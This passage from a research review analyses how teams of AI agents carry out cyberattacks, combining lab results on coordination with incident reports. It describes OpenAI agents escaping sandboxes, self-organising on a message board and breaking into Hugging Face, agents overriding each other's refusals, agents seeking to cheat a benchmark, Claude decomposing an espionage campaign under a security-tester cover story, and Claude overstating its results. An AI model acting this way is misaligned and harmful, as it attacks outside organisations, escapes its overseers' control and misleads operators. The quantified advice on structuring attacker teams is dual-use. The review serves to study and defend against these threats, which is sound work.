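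The study reports that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, where an orchestrator checks the members' work. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, only 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents, and centralised teams failed 53.7%.

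Teams also spend much of their effort on communication. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fit the curve 2.72·(n + 0.5)^1.724 to the number of turns for n agents, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams larger than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. The curve is based on only a few averages, so the exact limit is uncertain.

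Their statistical model explains a modest share of the variation, with an R² of 0.373 on held-out results. An earlier version, which Kim and colleagues described in January 2026, covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks and had an R² of 0.513. Most of the current model's predictive power comes from the language model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, which give an R² of 0.360 without any measure of coordination. The full model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested three newer language models on web browsing, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best.

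### Hand-offs and long contexts

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect losses from communication. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises.

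In one experiment, single agents and teams answered questions that require several steps of reasoning, using the same number of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, only slightly above the 38.0% of the best kind of team. With 100 tokens, teams did better than single agents, but that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully.

Two assumptions weaken the inequality as an argument against attacker teams. It assumes that the team has no information the single agent lacks, which was false for Kang and colleagues' best configuration, where the critic could see the target's hidden reasoning. It also assumes an ideal reader who makes full use of the context, but real models use long contexts imperfectly, and some text can make them refuse.

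Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the choice between a long context and a lossy hand-off. A task has L steps, each of which adds k tokens to the context, and a single agent becomes more likely to fail as its context grows. A team starts each agent with a fresh context but loses something at every hand-off. Both losses are measured as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so they can be added up. If each extra token in the context raises the loss per step by λ, and a hand-off costs h and uses a summary of s tokens, a team with one step per agent wins when

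L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In the example, each step adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02, so each hand-off lowers the chance of success by about 2%. The right-hand side is 21.5, so the team does better than a single agent on tasks of 22 or more steps. It would do even better with four or five steps per agent, because it would need fewer hand-offs.

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, which had to keep a running balance through a ledger whose later entries refer back to earlier ones. They measured the two drawbacks separately and predicted that a team of agents with five steps each would start to beat a single agent at 10 steps. The team won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine points of the predictions. The researchers didn't test shorter ledgers, where the single agent should have won. They also point out that one agent could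 get the same benefit by clearing its context between parts of the task, so the advantage doesn't require a team.

### When a voting team beats one agent

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse teams that combine yes-or-no answers by majority vote. They measure how far an agent is above chance by its bias, μ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so an agent that is right 52.5% of the time has a bias of 0.05. Four things determine whether a team can improve on this:

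- **Single-agent scaling.** An agent's bias grows with its budget x approximately as x^β. A larger β makes it more attractive to spend the whole budget on one agent.
- **Message fidelity.** If the receiver misreads an answer with probability e, the fidelity is γ = 1 − 2e.
- **Shared failures.** With probability ρ, all the agents in a group give the same answer, right or wrong. Otherwise they answer independently.
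- **Limited context.** An agent can read only as many messages as fit in its context, so a large team needs several layers of voting.

Suppose each voter combines answers from b agents, where b is odd. One layer multiplies a weak bias by about

α = γ·[ρ + (1 − ρ)·g]

where g = b·C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^(b − 1) is the gain from an independent majority vote. For groups of five, g is 1.875. If α is above 1, the signal grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If α is 1 or less, it dies out.

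Take groups of five with ρ = 0.4 and agents that are right 52.5% of the time. If receivers misread 5% of answers, γ is 0.9 and α is 1.37. If they misread 20%, γ is 0.6 and α is 0.92. Applying the full voting formula gives these accuracies:

| Layers of voting | Agents that answer | 5% misread | 20% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 25 | 54.7% | 52.1% |
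| 3 | 125 | 56.4% | 51.9% |

With the less reliable messages, 125 agents do worse than one of them would alone.

Even a growing signal may not justify the cost, because the same budget could make one agent stronger. The team has the advantage when

s > β, where s = ln α / ln b

provided that the budget is large enough to cover the communication and the team's accuracy hasn't levelled off. In the growing case, s is about 0.20. Ignoring the cost of messages, one agent with 125 times the budget would reach 54.1% if β were 0.1, and the team would win. If β were 0.3, that agent would reach 60.6% and beat the team. Liu and colleagues also prove that s can never exceed 0.5 for this kind of voting, so a team has no such advantage if a single agent improves at least as fast as the square root of its budget.

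Chains of agents do even worse if they only pass an answer along. Each hand-off multiplies the bias by γ. If each receiver misreads just 5% of answers, accuracy falls from 90% to 74% after five hand-offs and 64% after ten. A chain can still be useful if its members add new evidence.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory with simulations that follow its assumptions. They also argue that it fits the results of Kim and colleagues, but they didn't estimate β, γ or ρ from those experiments. The theory is therefore a plausible explanation of why teams succeed or fail, but not yet a reliable way to predict how well a particular attacker team will do.

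### One success is enough

Majority voting is the wrong rule for most attacks. If 15 attackers each have an independent 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 79% of the time, but a majority succeeds only about once in 30,000 tries. Failed attempts don't undo a success, though they cost money and may alert a defender.

Kim and colleagues' poor results for independent teams may not apply directly to attacks, because their program joined the members' outputs without a vote or a check, so one agent's mistakes went into the final answer. In their penetration tests, David and Gervais instead kept the best result from three independent agents, and this design succeeded most often. Three agents that voted did worse than a single agent, though they also tested fewer suspected vulnerabilities.

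Parallel search still depends on the judge and on how often the attackers fail together. Anchan and Sen give a formula for a system that needs only one correct answer. In terms of attacks, the chance of success is

r·[ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)^N)]

where p is one attacker's chance of success, N is the number of attackers and r is the chance that the judge recognises a success when there is one. With the 15 attackers above and a perfect judge, the chance falls from 79% to 59% if ρ is 0.3, and to 38% if ρ is 0.6. A judge that misses a tenth of the successes lowers each of these figures by a tenth. The formula leaves out false successes, which can do more damage by ending the attack early, as TAP's weaker evaluator did. A check of the target's environment or a secret flag avoids most of these problems.

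The formula also gives a rough estimate of shared failures in David and Gervais's tests. If three agents each have a 50.8% chance of success, but at least one succeeds only 64.2% of the time, ρ is about 0.64. That is high, but some of it comes from differences in how hard the services were and how capable the models were. The formula can't separate these effects from the tendency of similar agents to make the same mistakes.

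Using different models should reduce shared failures, though adding a weaker model may hurt performance more than the variety helps. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web browsing. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. A weak member should do less harm when the team needs only one success, because its failures only use up part of the budget. Mixing models helped slightly in *HoF-Bench*.

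### Which attacks each mechanism should affect

| Mechanism | Attacks where it should matter most | Tested on attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel search | Attacks with several possible routes and a reliable check of success | Yes, and extra attempts help even if the agents don't cooperate |
| Shared blind spots | Parallel attacks by copies of one model | Partly, by mixing models in searches for software flaws |
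| Smaller contexts | Long attacks that produce a lot of text from tools | Only indirectly |
| Lossy hand-offs | Chained attacks in which an early detail matters much later | Only indirectly |
| Independent checking | Attacks whose failures are hard to recognise or explain | Partly, with hacking agents and attacks on tool-using agents |

A jailbreak with five or ten turns is probably too short for smaller contexts to matter much. They are more likely to matter in an attack on a company network, where the attacker may run many commands and read long results. In their first experiment, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its rate of wrong answers stayed at around 5%, but at the greatest length it left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time, which it never did without the extra text. An attacker with a very long context might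 likewise keep its technical skill but forget a condition that the attack has to meet.

Hand-offs reduce the chance of success most in the same long attacks. Suppose an attack has 100 steps and each hand-off lowers the chance of success by about 2%. Even if the agents make no other mistakes, handing over after every step leaves about a 14% chance of success, and handing over after every five steps leaves about 68%. A team can reduce this loss by passing on exact facts instead of a summary. Anchan and Sen cite a system that solved a million-step puzzle by passing on its complete state each time. A network attacker can't record everything, but it can keep a database of passwords and captured machines, as Incalmo does.

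The penetration tests show signs of both effects. Some teams that shortened their histories lost important clues, and one attack succeeded after a helper took over in a fresh context. But the frameworks differed in many other ways. A proper test would keep the model, tools and total tokens the same and vary only how often the attacker starts a new context and how much it carries over.

The evidence for independent checking is somewhat stronger. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised teams left out necessary information 8.3% of the time, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Bouchari and colleagues' evaluator also made hacking agents succeed a little more consistently.

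A checker is less useful if it has the same blind spots as the agent it checks. A checker that would normally catch 90% of failures catches only 45% if it shares the cause of half of them. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context may share fewer of these causes, but they haven't tested this hypothesis. New evidence, such as the target's reasoning in Kang and colleagues' tests, is a more reliable advantage. An attacker team therefore has more to gain from a checker that can see something the attacker can't than from a second session of the same model reading the same text.

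## What do real attacks show about multi-agent threats?

Real attacks show that groups of AI agents can attack many organisations at once and can organise a large intrusion without anyone telling them to. They don't show that a group is more likely than a single agent to break into a given target, because nobody sent a single agent against the same targets. The clearest gains are in speed and the number of victims, which most of the laboratory tests don't measure.

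In some of these incidents, spies or criminals directed the agents. In others, OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations during training and testing, although nobody had told them to.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

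The attackers built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some Claude sessions acted as orchestrators, splitting each operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or sorting stolen data, and passing these to other sessions. The program kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. An operator who needed ten minutes for every four hours of agent work could supervise 24 such intrusions at once.

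In practice the number was probably lower, because someone had to check the results. Claude often overstated what it had found, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Hacking agents made similar mistakes in the penetration tests, where a false flag usually ended the attack, but in the real attack each false success used up the operators' time.

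Dividing the work also had a benefit that penetration tests can't measure. Each small task looked legitimate by itself, and the sessions that carried it out didn't have the malicious context, so a model that might have refused the whole operation could still do the parts. But the operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude's cooperation, so the cover story might have worked on a single session too.

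### Criminal campaigns against many targets

By 2026, criminals could get similar programs for free. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Reuters report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the open-source tool Cairn to send agents against more than 1,200 online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. A researcher at the security company NorForge discovered the campaign, which affected more than 100 companies. If that figure counts break-ins, the agents broke into about 8% of the shops.

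Each successful attack cost about $50 in tokens, but it is unclear whether that figure includes the cost of failed attacks. If attacking each shop cost $50 regardless of the outcome, and 100 attacks succeeded, the total cost was about $600 per success, which is still cheap for a criminal who steals payment data.

The companies confirmed less than the headline suggests. Deere found no sign that the hacker had accessed sensitive information, SharkNinja said the affected site held no sensitive data, and Cummins was still investigating a site run by a supplier. However, NorForge found that at least one Cairn user had stolen credit card details.

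Dupré doesn't describe how the agents divided the work or whether they shared results. They had little need to share them, because an attacker learns little about one shop's weaknesses from another's unless both run the same software. The "swarm" may have been closer to many single attackers than to a team.

CyberStrikeAI divides the work much more explicitly. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on three attackers whose servers the security company TrendAI found exposed. One of them used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool that did much worse than two plain coding agents in the comparison by Peng and colleagues. The tool split the attack among 44 agents, whose tasks ranged from finding weaknesses to copying out data and writing reports.

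At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, "were subjected to validation activity" in a short period in October 2026, meaning that the agents tested suspected weaknesses but did not necessarily break into all of them. Every organisation had a report in the same format, which TrendAI takes as evidence that the platform ran the process and a person didn't write the notes by hand. It is unknown how much the operator chose or approved, or which model the agents used.

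The other two attackers relied more on people. In one case, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building. The attacker stole land records, Windows credentials and email data during the 24-day campaign. In the other case, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. The clearest evidence of theft therefore came from a less automated operation.

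Attacking many targets doesn't require a team either. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, a software vendor's summary and a fairly weak source, describes an investigation by the security group Unit 42. One operator sent a single agent, running on a DeepSeek model, against about 460 targets. Most of the attempts failed, and Unit 42 confirmed results on 14 systems, or about 3%. That rate is lower than in the Cairn campaign, but the comparison is weak evidence about teams because the models, tools and targets all differed. The same summary describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems in which an orchestrated system used up to eight sub-agents.

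Cisco Talos, a security research group, reports that scaling up criminal campaigns was one of the main uses of AI it observed, and that the people doing this varied widely in skill.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

No criminal directed OpenAI's agents. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco Talos, describes how agents in OpenAI's training and tests left their closed environments from June 2026 and accessed outside websites and databases, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May.

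The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had instructions to attack test programs but none to attack anyone else.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service they all used. They used this message board to organise an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

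According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, confirms that the attacker accessed internal datasets and credentials. The company later found that the only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

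The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and attributes them to "the agent". Investigators with access to OpenAI's records found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face had noticed a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" but evidently couldn't tell from its logs how many agents were behind them. Outside estimates of how many agents took part in other attacks may be just as unreliable.

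This also happened outside hacking tests. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports that OpenAI agents broke into an Australian health statistics site while trying to answer questions about Australia. They downloaded unpublished statistics but no patient data. Transluce, an AI safety nonprofit, also linked OpenAI's agents to attacks on Data USA, a public data service. It found a similar attack on a university library but couldn't establish whose agents were responsible.

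### How 1,200 agents divided the work

The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning, and the message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

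The incident began when one agent asked for help on an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second took over the research. It noticed that many agents were duplicating each other's work and began handing out assignments, which recipients often passed on in part to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that started with the second agent.

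Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy" with a boss. That overstates how centralised it was. The main coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and others led the attack on Hugging Face. METR also sorted the messages by purpose:

| Purpose of the message | Number |
|---|---|
| Sharing information or ideas | 37,386 |
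| Asking a question or making a request | 19,261 |
| Reporting a result | 6,716 |
| Coordinating work | 3,810 |
| Automatic log entries | 3,115 |

Some of the requests were probably assignments too, but agents mostly used the board to share what they knew.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly such a group can change direction. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon, a third agent could run its own programs on the servers. The agents then specialised in different parts of the intrusion, which they called "lanes", and several assigned others to lanes. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part.

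The agents also made rules to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could send HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan, and some shared files had an owner, the only agent allowed to change them. These rules worked unevenly. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the missing file. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, received no answer and went ahead.

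Messages from other agents also affected whether an agent refused. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". In other cases, agents left the board because they considered the hacking unethical, and a group rejected a plan to email the owner of a dataset. A refusal in the laboratory tests usually stops one session, whereas in a group one willing agent can talk others out of refusing, or a reluctant one can hold the others back.

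### Did the coordination help?

The agents never found a general way to trick the benchmark's scoring, which was their goal. METR judges that they still passed several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. The best argument for this is that some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. An agent near the end of its budget had little left to lose, and the others could use what it learned. A single attacker can't sacrifice one run to inform another unless something carries the result over.

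But METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another group's programs were blocking its work and that the group had ignored requests to pause. Hundreds of agents also spent days on a project that gained them nothing because it rested on a mistake. They had worked out the correct answers to their tasks early on, but had read that the scoring would reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check this, so they could have submitted those answers and passed.

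The agents shared a blind spot. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, many had read the same paper, and the newcomers learned the false assumption from the board. Adding more agents didn't make the error easier to find. One agent that submitted its answer and could report the outcome would have been more useful than another hundred researchers.

The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The broad outline is more reliable than the individual stories because it agrees with OpenAI's account and with Hugging Face's logs of the intrusion. But OpenAI also supplied the data, so its account isn't a fully independent check.

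Coordination may have depended on a few agents. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once for unknown reasons. Among them were the runs of all 11 agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but the simultaneous loss of so many ordinary participants or the lack of useful findings at Hugging Face could also explain the drop.

### Fixed roles and shared notes

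Laboratory teams mostly have fixed roles and a program in charge. The espionage campaign looked much like them, with people added at the important decisions, while OpenAI's agents organised themselves:

| | X-Teaming | Espionage campaign | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work | A fixed program | Claude sessions and a program, under human direction | The agents themselves |
| When roles are set | Before the attack | As each operation is split up | During the attack |
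| What members share | One conversation with its scores | Records kept by the program | A board open to all |
| Who checks the results | A judge model | People | Other agents, in some cases |

The closest laboratory equivalents to the board are shared records, such as Incalmo's database and the map in *ASPIRE*. Removing these records made attacks fail or succeed less often, which is consistent with the board being important. But the laboratory records have a fixed format and a program that maintains them, while OpenAI's agents had to work out their own ways of organizing the board. The main list of messages grew to 14 megabytes, so agents set up separate mailboxes to avoid reading all of it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began publishing keys that others could use to verify their messages.

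Kim and colleagues found that communication leaves too little budget for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. That limit applies when members share one fixed budget, whereas each of OpenAI's 1,200 agents had its own, and many used millions of tokens. OpenAI describes this as pooling computing power across separate tests. The agents could also choose what to read on the board instead of exchanging messages with every other member.

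Self-organisation may be less common in deliberate attacks, because a criminal can program the division of labour. Fetterman notes that attack frameworks such as ARTEX largely replace improvised public services with purpose-built infrastructure. Defenders could still look for the habits he expects to carry over, including stored results, bursts of activity separated by pauses, and labels that show which agent has which job.

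### What parallel agents buy

Fetterman quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI on the cost of using more agents to finish faster. If four agents solve a problem in half the time one would need, the attacker pays for four half-length runs, which cost twice as much as one full run. More generally, if n agents finish s times as fast as one, they cost n/s times as much.

Using twice the tokens to finish an attack in half the time can be worthwhile because defenders may remove an intruder before it finishes. Suppose they have a 3% chance of removing it each hour. An attack that takes 48 hours has a 23% chance of finishing, and one that takes 24 hours has a 48% chance. Doubling the tokens roughly doubles the chance of success, so the attacker's cost per success hardly changes, but the results come a day sooner.

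The example assumes that four agents are no easier to notice than one, which is doubtful. In early July, OpenAI's agents generated so much traffic that they crashed the internal service they were using, which triggered a security investigation. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face attack also failed, according to Fortune (2026), and every failure can leave evidence. But the company told Fortune that agents also give defenders more evidence to interpret, and let an attacker try more routes and replace failed ones faster.

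Spreading agents over separate victims avoids Brown's penalty almost completely. If one agent takes a day to attack a shop, it would need more than three years to attack 1,200 shops. With 1,200 agents, the job would take one day and about the same number of tokens, and the agents wouldn't have to cooperate.

For this kind of attacker, the right measure is victims per dollar, not success rate per target. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget of B produces about Bp/c victims. Suppose a careful team succeeds 30% of the time at $300 per target, and a cheap agent succeeds 8% of the time at $50. With $6,000, the team would attack 20 targets and break into six, while the cheap agent would attack 120 and break into nine or ten. The team would still score far higher on most benchmarks, because they measure success per target.

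Among the penetration tests that report costs, the single agent was cheaper per success in David and Gervais's tests, but the three-role team was cheaper in those of Bouchari and colleagues. For a spy who needs access to one particular ministry, the other 119 targets are worthless, so success per target still matters most, and a team that raises it only slightly may be worth paying for.

### Why incidents can't settle the comparison

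Known incidents are a biased sample. TrendAI could study its three attackers because they had left their servers exposed. Campaigns that fail early or go undetected rarely get reported, so the published cases can't be used to estimate the overall success rate of agent attacks.

Many of the accounts also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. NorForge, TrendAI and Cisco sell security products or services, and frightening attacks help them do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons both to minimise their own failures and to present their models as powerful. Anthropic argues in its report that the abilities behind the attack also make Claude crucial for defence. OpenAI warns of attackers that are faster, larger in scale and better coordinated than people, which is plausible, but one accident can't establish it. METR took no payment for its investigation, though OpenAI gave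 it free use of its models, set the period it could examine and could remove confidential details.

OpenAI may have the data for a better comparison. It launched tens of thousands of agents on the same benchmark, and only about 1,200 of them used the main board. Researchers could compare how far agents with the same task and budget got with and without access to the board. But agents that found the board were more often stuck and had often been running longer, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. A controlled experiment would give some agents a shared board from the start, keep the others separate, and run both groups in a properly isolated environment.
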